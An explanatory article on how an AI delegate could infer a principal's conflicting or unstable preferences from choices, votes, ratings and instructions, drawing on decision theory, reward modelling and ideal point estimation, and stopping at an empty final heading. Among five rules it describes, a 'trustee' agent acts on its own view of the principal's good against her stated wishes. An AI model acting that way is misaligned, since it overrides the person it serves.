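# How an AI agent could infer and act on a person's unstable or inconsistent preferences

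## Acting for someone whose preferences shift or conflict

An AI delegate is any AI system that makes decisions on behalf of someone else, called the principal. It may vote, buy or negotiate, and the principal lives with the result. A principal can also be an elected or appointed representative who hands decisions to such a system. The delegate has to infer what its principal wants from past choices, votes, ratings and instructions, which often conflict. Philosophers, economists and psychologists studied such conflicts long before anyone built AI agents, and most of the concepts come from their work.

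Dana, a hypothetical principal, owns shares in about forty companies and lives in California, where ballots carry many measures. She lets one AI agent vote her shares, decide her votes on the measures and do her household shopping. She has told it that companies should disclose their emissions, but last spring she voted against four of the six proposals that asked them to. Two years ago she wrote that she opposed all new public borrowing, but in November she voted for a school bond. She asks for the cheapest decent appliance, then exchanges it for a more expensive one. She has left almost no record of her views on water districts and judges. A seventh emissions proposal is now up for a vote, with a deadline.

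Parts of this arrangement already exist. ESG Dive reported in January 2026 that JPMorgan's asset and wealth management arm would use AI instead of proxy advisers, the outside firms that recommend how to vote shares, for companies listed in the United States. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, an essay by a political scientist, argues for a more personal agent trained on one voter's values. California's November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions and a 128-page official guide, and such an agent would read every page equally closely. Shopping agents are easy to get but little used. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites a New York Times figure of $20 million for the orders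 that AI agents placed through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in total over the same days a year earlier.

### Preferences and utility

In decision theory, a preference is a comparison. Dana prefers A to B if she considers A more desirable. A preference relation collects such comparisons over a set of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* starts from "at least as good as", which can be written ≽. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, Dana strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, she is indifferent between them.

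These comparisons form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Completeness requires that for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A utility function u gives every option a number, so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preference relation is complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same preferences as 100, 2, 1. A system that optimises on someone's behalf needs a number to maximise. If Dana's preferences contain a gap or a loop, no utility function represents them, and whatever number the delegate maximises is based partly on something other than her preferences.

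### Four reasons a record may not add up

One reversed answer in Dana's record could mean any of four things, and a delegate that confuses them will respond wrongly.

A person's preferences may be inconsistent, meaning they conflict at a single point in time. On the same afternoon, she might support a proposal worded one way, reject the same proposal worded another way, and stand by both answers.

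Dana's preferences may really have changed, perhaps because her daughter started at the school that the bond pays for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists several grounds for thinking that people's preferences change, and not only their circumstances. Habit and imitation explain a good deal of behaviour, appetites follow blood sugar and hormones, most people remember wanting different things as children, and self-restraint would make little sense if nobody's wants could change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, however, argued in 1977 that fixed tastes, together with changes in prices and income, can account for addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising. On their view, a delegate should update its picture of Dana's situation but not of her values.

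The flip may also be noise. Perhaps she was tired or clicked the wrong box. Noise is common even in serious decisions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found that people asked which of two patients should get a kidney changed their answer to a repeated question 6–20% of the time. Noise and real change both make preferences unstable, but only real change gives the delegate a reason to follow the newer answer.

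Dana may instead have no settled view. Her preferences are then incomplete, meaning that they leave some options unranked without calling them equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies these gaps by whether they could be resolved. Some would resolve in only one way if Dana had the facts or thought for ten minutes. Others could resolve in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. A few may never resolve because the options have no common measure, as in the entry's example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which thirty students each trained an AI agent to vote on real shareholder proposals for them, and on many issues the students were not sure what they thought. Sometimes the AI put into words a principle that felt right once they saw it, and at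 other times it seemed to be doing their thinking for them. The agent may be unable to tell these two cases apart.

### Cycles and the money pump

The clearest case of inconsistent preferences is a cycle. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a new professor in 1955 who is offered three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B because the better title matters more to her than the extra $500, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A because the extra $1,000 matters more to her than the title. Since A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, no utility function can represent her preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

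Suppose a woman holds contract A but prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. A corrupt dean can exploit this by charging her $20 for each swap. She may trade A for C, C for B, and B for A, which leaves her with her original contract and $60 poorer, and the dean can then start again. Dana's preferences about appliances are circular in the same way if she will pay $100 more for a better washing machine but not $200 more. An agent that carried out every swap she approved could take her through the same kind of cycle.

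An obvious objection is that nobody with foresight would fall for it. Suppose the professor knows that exactly three offers are coming, with a single fee due at the last. She can reason backwards from the third offer, where she would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A minus the fee, which she likes less than C. So she takes C at the first offer, refuses the second and loses nothing.

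Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. The exploiter first offers to let her keep A for a small fee, with no more offers if she pays. If she refuses, he offers B in place of A, and if she refuses that, C in place of A. She knows she would take C at the end, because she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus the fee, so she pays to keep what she already had, even though she knew which offers were coming.

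The money-pump argument works only if she will pay at least a little for any swap she prefers, which critics dispute. Their objection is a weaker defence for software that trades all day with sellers who choose the order of the offers.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Few people announce a cycle. A subtler inconsistency appears when someone gives the same information in two forms, and the classic evidence is Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value, the average payoff over many plays. One typical pair was:

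- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (expected value $3.95)
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (expected value $3.94)

In the first experiment 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. If both answers reflected the same values, the students should have put a higher price on the bet they picked. But 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safer bet.

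Lichtenstein and Slovic used a small model to test whether the reversals could be noise. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet, and let choices and prices each have their own error rate. The observed frequencies then determine the product p(1 − p). That product can't exceed 0.25 for any probability, but the three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. Even at the nearest possible value, p = 0.5, pure error would make reversals equally common in both directions. In the first experiment, 42.5% of the responses were reversals in the predicted direction and 3.1% were reversals in the other.

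People's preferences still reversed when they gambled with real money. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) repeated the experiment at a casino in Las Vegas. Gamblers who had chosen the safer of two favourable bets priced the long shot higher in 185 of 229 cases, or 81%. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards too little, while a straight choice offers no such starting point. Later researchers have proposed rival explanations, and some psychologists go further and hold that people construct a preference as they answer.

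What Dana picks and what she says things are worth both look like good evidence of her preferences, but a delegate would buy different things depending on which it learned from. She may also stand by both answers. In the 1971 study, the experimenter interviewed eleven students whose choices conflicted with their valuations and pressed them to resolve the conflict. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after he showed them how he could exploit the conflict to keep taking points from them. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

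### Preferences that flip as the date approaches

Time produces a conflict of its own. Suppose Dana values a future sum by dividing it by one plus the delay in days:

value = amount / (1 + delay)

Suppose a person values a payment at its dollar amount divided by one plus the delay in days. She prefers $10 now (10/1 = 10) to $15 tomorrow (15/2 = 7.5), but she prefers $15 in eleven days (15/12 = 1.25) to $10 in ten days (10/11 ≈ 0.91). These can be the same two payments, ranked ten days apart, so she can prefer to wait for the $15 today and still want the $10 once it is available. The two values are equal (both 5) when the $10 is exactly one day away, so her preference switches during the last day.

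Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. The standard economic model instead divides a payment's value by (1 + r) raised to the power of the delay, where r is a fixed discount rate. Each extra day of delay then reduces the value by the same proportion, so which of two dated payments a person prefers never changes.

If Dana tells a delegate on the first of the month to save her bonus, she will give it a different instruction on payday, and the delegate can predict this. None of the everyday descriptions fits her case well. Her formula stayed the same throughout, so her tastes did not change in the ordinary sense, and she did not slip.

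### Why a delegate needs a rule

The delegate must decide what to do about Friday's vote even if these questions are still unresolved. If it abstains, the other shareholders decide without Dana, and if it doesn't buy a washing machine, she goes without one. It therefore needs a reason to do nothing, just as it would for any other option.

A delegate cannot follow the natural rule of taking the best option when preferences form a cycle. The best option must be at least as good as every alternative, and in the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A every option loses to another. A weaker rule, to take any option that no other beats, can handle preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked, but it also selects nothing from this cycle. Other rules do select an option, but each adds something that was not in Dana's preferences. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed in 1986 that even when a person can rank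 options on each separate aspect, such as price or quality, no method of combining those rankings meets four plausible conditions and always gives a complete and transitive result.

Even an agent that follows instructions to the letter has to choose how to handle what they leave out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The agent had no wishes of its own, but it treated anything the traveller hadn't excluded as acceptable.

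Researchers and philosophers have defended five broad rules for such cases. An agent can correct Dana's preferences, treating the conflicts as signs of error and acting on the preferences it finds behind them. It can mirror her, doing what she would have said or chosen, errors included. Political theorists call this the delegate model, and *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) likens it to training a system simply to imitate past human choices. The agent can act as a trustee, using its own view of what serves her even when that goes against what she wants this week. It can stay uncertain and keep asking her, which takes some of her time. Or it can act only where her conflicting preferences agree and leave everything else unchanged.

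## Inferring preferences from choices, votes, ratings and statements

All five rules need an estimate of what Dana wants, even if the agent then overrules it. Her agent can base this estimate on her choices, votes, ratings and written statements. Economists call the preferences implied by a person's choices "revealed preferences" and the ones a person describes "stated preferences". Most inference methods assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often than worse ones but make random errors.

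### Turning choices into scores

The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score u. The chance that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

If options A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by 1, 88% by 2 and 95% by 3. A person who fits the model therefore makes most of her errors between options that she values almost equally.

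The formula follows from a simple account of how people decide. Each time Dana compares two washing machines, she misjudges the value of each by a random amount and picks the one that seems better. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that these errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

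Software estimates the scores by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. If Dana picked A over B in 7 of 10 comparisons, A's best-fitting lead over B is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or 0.85. The scores also predict her choices between options she has never compared. If she picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, A leads C by 1.69, and the model predicts she will pick A over C 84% of the time. The first two percentages determine the third, as *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) points out.

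A reward model extends the method to options too numerous to list, such as every answer a chatbot could give. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A neural network reads a request and an answer and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the network to lower this quantity across all the comparisons:

loss = −ln(the chance the model gave to the answer that the person preferred)

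A prediction of 84% gives a loss of 0.17 if the person preferred that answer and 1.83 if she preferred the other one. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry as the predominant model of preference in it. Dana's agent could fit a similar network to her past votes and use it to score the seventh emissions proposal from the wording alone.

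### What happens to a cycle

Suppose Dana picks washing machine A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time. A model that predicts her choices from the differences between the machines' scores would need A to score 0.85 higher than B, B 0.85 higher than C, and C 0.85 higher than A. These three differences would add up to about 2.5, but they must add up to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. Dong and colleagues use a cycle of this form to show that no single set of scores can fit all three comparisons.

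Each machine wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other. If the three pairs appear equally often, the software's best fit therefore gives all three machines the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. Someone who knew about the cycle could guess Dana's choices correctly 70% of the time. But her scores are the same as those of a person who doesn't care which machine she gets and picks at random, so an agent that looks only at the scores can't tell whether her preferences conflict or she has none.

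The scores are equal only if the record is balanced. If Dana never compared C with A, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly, ranks A first and predicts that she would pick A over C 84% of the time. She would actually pick C 70% of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies this sensitivity to the sample as a key limitation of training from human feedback. This sensitivity matters more for a shopping agent, because the shop often decides which products appear side by side.

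Richer models can represent cyclic preferences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built four sets of cyclic comparisons from ratings of chatbot answers on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Bradley-Terry reward models predicted between 50% and 63% of the comparisons correctly, where guessing would get 50%. A model that describes each answer with several numbers instead of one predicted them all correctly. On an ordinary benchmark, the richer model's advantage fell to 7.4 percentage points when built on a small language model and 1.3 points when built on a larger one.

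The simplest such model represents each option as an arrow in a plane instead of a point on a line. The lead of A over B is the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. Three arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart, give each machine a lead of 0.87 over the next, which corresponds to a 70% chance that Dana chooses it over that one. This reproduces her cycle almost exactly, but no machine ranks highest, so the agent knows more about her preferences and still can't tell which machine to buy.

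Models that allow cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, are also harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) proved in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that no parametric model can represent cycles and keep a concave log-likelihood. Without concavity, the log-likelihood may have several peaks, so software that keeps improving the fit may stop at one that isn't the best.

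*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that cycles often arise because different aspects decide different comparisons. The number of cycles an agent finds therefore depends on how finely it describes the options. An agent that records only whether a machine is cheap or expensive cannot tell two expensive machines apart, so it will never notice a cycle that runs through both. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into the information lost in describing the options and the conflict that no single score can fit. A finer description loses less information but tends to expose more conflict. In their tests, which included ratings of jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Collecting more detail about Dana's purchases therefore won't necessarily make her preferences easier to fit with a single score.

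### Mixed contexts and the Borda count

A person can have consistent preferences in each situation and still leave a confusing record. Suppose Dana places 60% of her grocery orders on work nights, when she ranks a ready meal first, ingredients for pasta second and ingredients for a stew last. At weekends she ranks pasta first, stew second and the ready meal last. The agent's log records what she chose but not on which day.

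Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects a person's answers but never reaches the model, such as the day of the week, the criterion she was applying or, in pooled data, who she was. They proved that if every pair comes up equally often and the data are unlimited, the fitted scores rank the options by their average chance of winning against the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Dana's moods are in effect the voters:

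| Option | Beats ready meal | Beats pasta | Beats stew | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready meal | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Pasta | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Stew | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Pasta gets the highest score, although Dana prefers the ready meal to pasta 60% of the time. The agent will therefore buy the wrong dinner every work night. The result also depends on the stew, which is never her first choice. If the log contained only ready meals and pasta, the ready meal would come first.

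The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much each choice matters. Suppose that on nine trips in ten, Dana prefers a nonrefundable ticket because it saves her $10. On the tenth, her mother is ill and a refundable ticket is worth $500 more to her. The refundable ticket is worth $41 more on average, but the nonrefundable one gets the higher score because it wins 90% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example involving many people, in which a college advice chatbot learns to say little about grants for poorer students because most of its users are well off.

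The same paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data, because a comparison shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. If Dana gave each ticket a number that truly measured its value to her, ordinary regression would recover the average. But the numbers people give can be distorted too. The Las Vegas gamblers, for example, put higher prices on bets they had not chosen. The ranking fitted to comparisons still generally matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context shifts the value of every option by random amounts from the same distribution.

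Choices between two options may not even reveal that a person has separate moods. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C on half of her days and C, B, A on the other half will split 50–50 on every pair. So will someone who alternates between A, C, B and B, C, A, or someone who tosses a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports the general result that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types within a group of raters, and that rankings of three or more options are necessary. To separate Dana's moods, an agent should occasionally ask her to rank three options.

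As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the model estimate a range of values for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which. In one version, the visible features explained 89% of the variation in value when the data covered helpfulness alone, 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the mixture. The drop showed that the model lacked information that affected the ratings. They also tried a cautious rule that scored each answer by the bottom of its range. With another version of the model, this rule favoured a harmful answer over a safe one in 13% of test cases, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. From a wide range, an agent could infer that Dana's wants depend on something it hasn't recorded, but not which mood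 she is in tonight. It could learn that more easily by recording the day.

### Votes as positions on a scale

When the principal is an elected representative, the main record is usually a list of votes. Political scientists summarise such a list with an ideal point, a position on a political scale that they estimate from how the person voted. The model assumes that a lawmaker compares the outcome if the bill passes with the outcome if it fails and prefers the closer one, again with random errors. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, use squared distances and the same errors as in the Bradley-Terry model, which leads to the same curve. With errors of standard size:

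chance of a yes vote = 1 / (1 + e^−(f² − p²))

Here p is the lawmaker's distance from the outcome if the bill passes, and f is her distance if it fails. Suppose the bill would move policy from −0.5 to 1. A lawmaker at 0.5 has p = 0.5 and f = 1, so the exponent uses 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and she has a 68% chance of voting yes. A lawmaker at −0.5 has p = 1.5 and f = 0, and has about a 10% chance of voting yes. A lawmaker at 0.25, halfway between the two outcomes, is equally likely to vote either way.

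Nobody observes these positions directly, so software estimates the positions of all the lawmakers and the features of all the bills together, using the full record of who voted how. To place Dana on a scale, her agent would therefore need other people's votes on the same measures as well as her own.

The method can explain some apparent contradictions. Dana supports emissions disclosure but voted against four of six proposals for it. If those four were for much more disclosure than the two she supported, a single preference for moderate disclosure explains all six votes. An agent that only counted her votes would conclude that she opposed disclosure.

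### What a representative's votes hide

A vote reveals a lawmaker's position only if it is sincere. In November 2021 six progressive Democrats in the US House of Representatives, known as the Squad, voted with conservative Republicans against an infrastructure bill. They did so to keep their bargaining power over a larger package of spending on childcare, health and climate, not because they objected from the right. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows how such protest votes distort the estimates that standard methods produce. One widely used method ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of the Squad, as more conservative than 69% of the Democrats in the House of 2019–2020.

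Their remedy gives each vote an optional correction that changes the probability of a yes vote. Each correction is penalized, so the model explains most votes by position alone and treats only a few as exceptions. This moved Ocasio-Cortez's estimated position from 0.475 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 for the most liberal member to 1 for the most conservative. When four lawmakers cast 80 protest votes each in simulations with known positions, the standard method's errors for them exceeded 0.6, while the corrected estimates stayed within 0.2 of the truth.

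The method has a drawback for a delegate: it identifies protest votes by their poor fit with the rest of the record, so it can also mistake sincere exceptions for protests. If a lawmaker broke with her party because she had thought hard about one bill, the correction would set aside the vote that was most informative about her.

Vote trading causes a similar problem. Two lawmakers may agree to support each other's bills, so each one's voting record includes a vote for a bill she may not want. An agent that inferred a lawmaker's preferences from that record would vote for such bills again without getting anything in return.

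Party discipline has the opposite effect and makes members look more alike than they are. In 2014 the upper house of the Swiss parliament replaced votes by show of hands with electronic voting and began to publish how each member voted. *Transparency in parliamentary voting* (Benesch, Bütler and Hofer, 2018) compared decisions on identical votes in the two chambers, using the lower house as a control group. After the change, members of the upper house broke with their party's majority less often. *Who Benefits from More Transparency in Parliamentary Voting?* (2019), by the same three researchers, describes the data, which cover 298 final votes and about 68,000 individual decisions. The earlier decisions were collected from videos of the sessions. Publication gives an agent a record to learn from, but the published votes probably reflect party discipline more than unpublished ones would, since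 the members' convictions had presumably not changed with the voting system.

A single scale can mislead even when every vote is sincere, because some lawmakers are left-wing on one subject and centrist on another. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) lets a lawmaker's position vary by issue. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (2020) found that Senator Bernie Sanders looked fairly moderate on a single fixed scale. A method that used two dimensions and votes from several sessions ranked him as the third most extreme Democrat.

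### Telling change from noise in votes

Dynamic models let the ideal point move over time. The standard one for US Supreme Court justices, which Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn published in 2002, treats each justice's position in a term as last term's position plus a random step. Assuming larger steps makes the estimates follow real changes faster, but it also makes them more likely to show a change when a justice has only cast a few odd votes.

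Whether a person's preferences appear to change can also depend on the shape of the scale. The Martin-Quinn model shows Justice Hugo Black starting as a liberal and drifting towards the centre, and Justice William Douglas becoming steadily more liberal from 1960. *Dynamic Factor Models for Binary Data in Circular Spaces* (2023) fits the same court's votes with positions on a circle instead of a line, so that the far left and far right are neighbours, and finds both men fairly stable. Rankings seem less sensitive to the choice of model. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) tested another dynamic model on votes from 1937 to 2021. It fitted better than Martin-Quinn, but the two models largely agreed on how to rank the justices, especially over the last 40 years. An agent can probably use such a model to judge which of two judges is more liberal, but it should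 be more careful about concluding that its own principal has changed her mind.

### Agents built from Swiss parliamentary records

An ideal point is a single number, so it leaves out the reasons a lawmaker gives in speeches. To include more of a lawmaker's record, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) uses language models in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis from Toulouse. In one chapter, he builds agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, using their votes and speeches and their parties' documents from December 2003 to December 2023.

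A language model reads the documents on each subject, such as tax or immigration, and turns them into a network that links documents, policies, votes and the groups each policy affects. When a new bill comes up, the lawmaker's agent searches this network and writes a statement of the lawmaker's position, with supporting evidence. Gudiño-Rosero gives the agent the lawmaker's recorded vote, and the agent explains that vote rather than predicting it.

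The chapter then tests whether the agents can jointly speak for a party. Another language model drafts four joint statements of up to 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Every agent comments on each draft, and the best-rated draft becomes the basis for the next round, for five rounds. Gudiño-Rosero groups the lawmakers into factions by how they had voted and counts a faction as covered if its agents rate themselves as mostly represented. The chapter compares the results with the party's own press release for each of twelve bills that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026.

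The agents' statements covered clearly more factions than the press release in 47 of 62 cases. They did so on 9 of 10 bills for The Centre and 10 of 12 for the Social Democrats, but only 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party. Press releases are a weak baseline, though, because parties write them to persuade voters and look united.

The agents also did the grading, so the result depends on how well they stand in for the lawmakers. To check this, the thesis compares the agents' ratings of the press releases with ratings that a language model produced from the same lawmakers' later speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats, 0.54 for the Greens and 0.43 for the Liberals, but only 0.25 for The Centre and 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative views may be more varied, or that politicians on the left more often say outright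 what they want done. Bias in the language model's training data is another possibility. Whatever the cause, the method represents some politicians much better than others, so a lawmaker on the right would have less reason to trust her agent.

### From free text to a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. To predict a person's choice from her own words, a developer can give the model her statement and two numbered options, and ask which she would pick. If the model gives "1" a probability of 60% and "2" a probability of 15%, with the rest spread over other words, the predicted chance that she picks option 1 is 60/75, or 80%. Zhang and colleagues describe preference models that work much like this, and note that the order of the options affects the answer. In the Toulouse thesis's tests on Brazilian policy proposals, some models gave the same answer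 in both orders less than 70% of the time. An agent can ask in both orders, average the probabilities, and treat a disagreement as a sign that it doesn't know which option she would pick.

Free text can also be converted into a rating. Models asked for a score from 1 to 5 tend to choose one near the middle, so Gudiño-Rosero has each agent write a one-sentence verdict instead. Software then measures how close the verdict is in meaning to five reference sentences, ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and turns the similarities into a weighted average such as 3.79.

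Every statement leaves gaps, which the model fills with what it has learned about people in general. When Dana writes that companies should disclose their emissions, she says nothing about cost, deadlines or small suppliers. The agent's prediction for the seventh proposal will therefore depend partly on her sentence and partly on what people who write such sentences usually want. The agent could instead fill the gaps by interviewing her or learning from what she does.

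### Choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang tested whether an AI agent can infer more about people's preferences from their choices or from their instructions. Between February and April 2026, 267 adults in the United States each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that these would serve as the test. Their payment could depend on the agents' decisions as well as their own, so they had reason to write useful instructions.

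The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a leading language model at the time. For each person, one agent saw only the 13 earlier choices and another saw only the written instructions. Agents with the choices predicted 74% of the new decisions, and agents with the instructions predicted 71%. Agents that knew nothing about the person predicted 65%, so most of the accuracy came from what people have in common.

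Two decisions on hard or revealing pairs of lotteries raised accuracy as much as a full set of instructions did, but two on easy pairs raised it only to 68%, because almost everyone answers those the same way. The language model did not use the data especially well. A standard economic model reached 75% accuracy from the same 13 choices, using one number for a person's attitude to risk and logistic errors of the kind described above.

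People's instructions did worse than their choices mainly because people found instructions hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions from a person's 13 choices, an agent that followed them scored 73%, about the same as the agent that saw the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and people's averaged 239. People wrote more about the "highest" prize and their "chance" of winning it, while Claude wrote more about "expected value".

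The gap was widest for people whose choices broke the standard theory of risk in a way that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Offered $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40, many people take the $30. Offered a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40, many of the same people choose the $40. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so a person who weighs each prize's utility by its probability should choose the same way in both. Ellis and Huang's lotteries gave each person up to four opportunities to show this kind of pattern. Among people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. With each additional instance, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 for the agent with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more parts, which are hard to put into words but still show up in choices.

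This is a problem for an agent because the people it most needs to observe are the worst at describing themselves. Richer models can treat such patterns as systematic errors, but Ellis and Huang count a prediction as correct if it matches what the person chose, even if the choice was a mistake, so their test measures how well an agent can imitate someone. The test also favors choices over other evidence, because the agents had to predict further choices.

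People were poor judges of which kind of evidence suited them. Choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Among those for whom it made a difference, only 56% picked the better agent to act for them, which is not reliably more than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, but their expectations were often wrong. Dana may therefore insist that her agent follow her written instructions when her past choices would serve her better, or the reverse.

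The main results held when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the models differed in how often they followed a person's instructions over their choices. The instructions and choices pointed to different lotteries in about a quarter of decisions. When given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. The customers of either company would not have chosen their agent's rule for resolving such conflicts themselves, and most would not know it had one.

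## Correcting for the principal's mistakes

Ellis and Huang tested how well agents could imitate people, including their mistakes. Researchers in economics and computer science have long argued that an agent acting on someone's behalf should not aim to imitate them. In their view, people have underlying preferences, but mistakes distort how their behaviour reflects those preferences, so the agent should model the mistakes and serve the underlying preferences.

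The simplest cases involve false beliefs. If Dana walks to a noodle shop that closed last week, she probably thought it was still open. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give a harder example: someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program could predict this person's behaviour very well without identifying what they value. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe the same problem in recommender systems, which predict clicks to try to learn preferences, although people often click mindlessly. They imagine a "smart pantry" that restocks the kitchen based on what its owner eats. Such a pantry would keep buying the biscuits that its owner eats at midnight and wishes were not there.

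People often agree that they have made a mistake. When Lichtenstein and Slovic's experimenter challenged eleven students about their answers, nine no longer stood by them. An agent that served the original answers would have acted on preferences those nine students went on to reject. An agent also can't avoid judging whether a choice was a mistake by taking every choice at face value, because that assumes the person never errs.

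### From behaviour to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each outcome or action is, and software searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Even under this assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives every outcome the same reward fits anything Dana does, because it makes all her choices equally good.

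To work backwards, the software needs a model of the planner, the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, with all its errors and biases. If it assumes a perfect planner, one careless purchase can rule out Dana's true reward function. Most researchers therefore assume noisy rationality:

chance of an action ∝ e^(β × value of the action)

The value includes the later rewards that the action makes possible. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best action. With two options and β = 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

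Random errors in a person's choices tend to cancel out as the record grows, but systematic errors don't, so a longer record makes the agent more confident in the wrong answer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much this harms inference by simulating people whose rewards and biases they knew. Software that treated systematic errors as random could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a person who plans only a few moves ahead walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for her to consider. Software that assumes she considered both infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse.

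Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than perfect behaviour, if the software models the bias correctly. They simulated drivers with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they preferred, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing (0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behaviour revealed 0.70 units.

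### How one lapse changes the inferred preference

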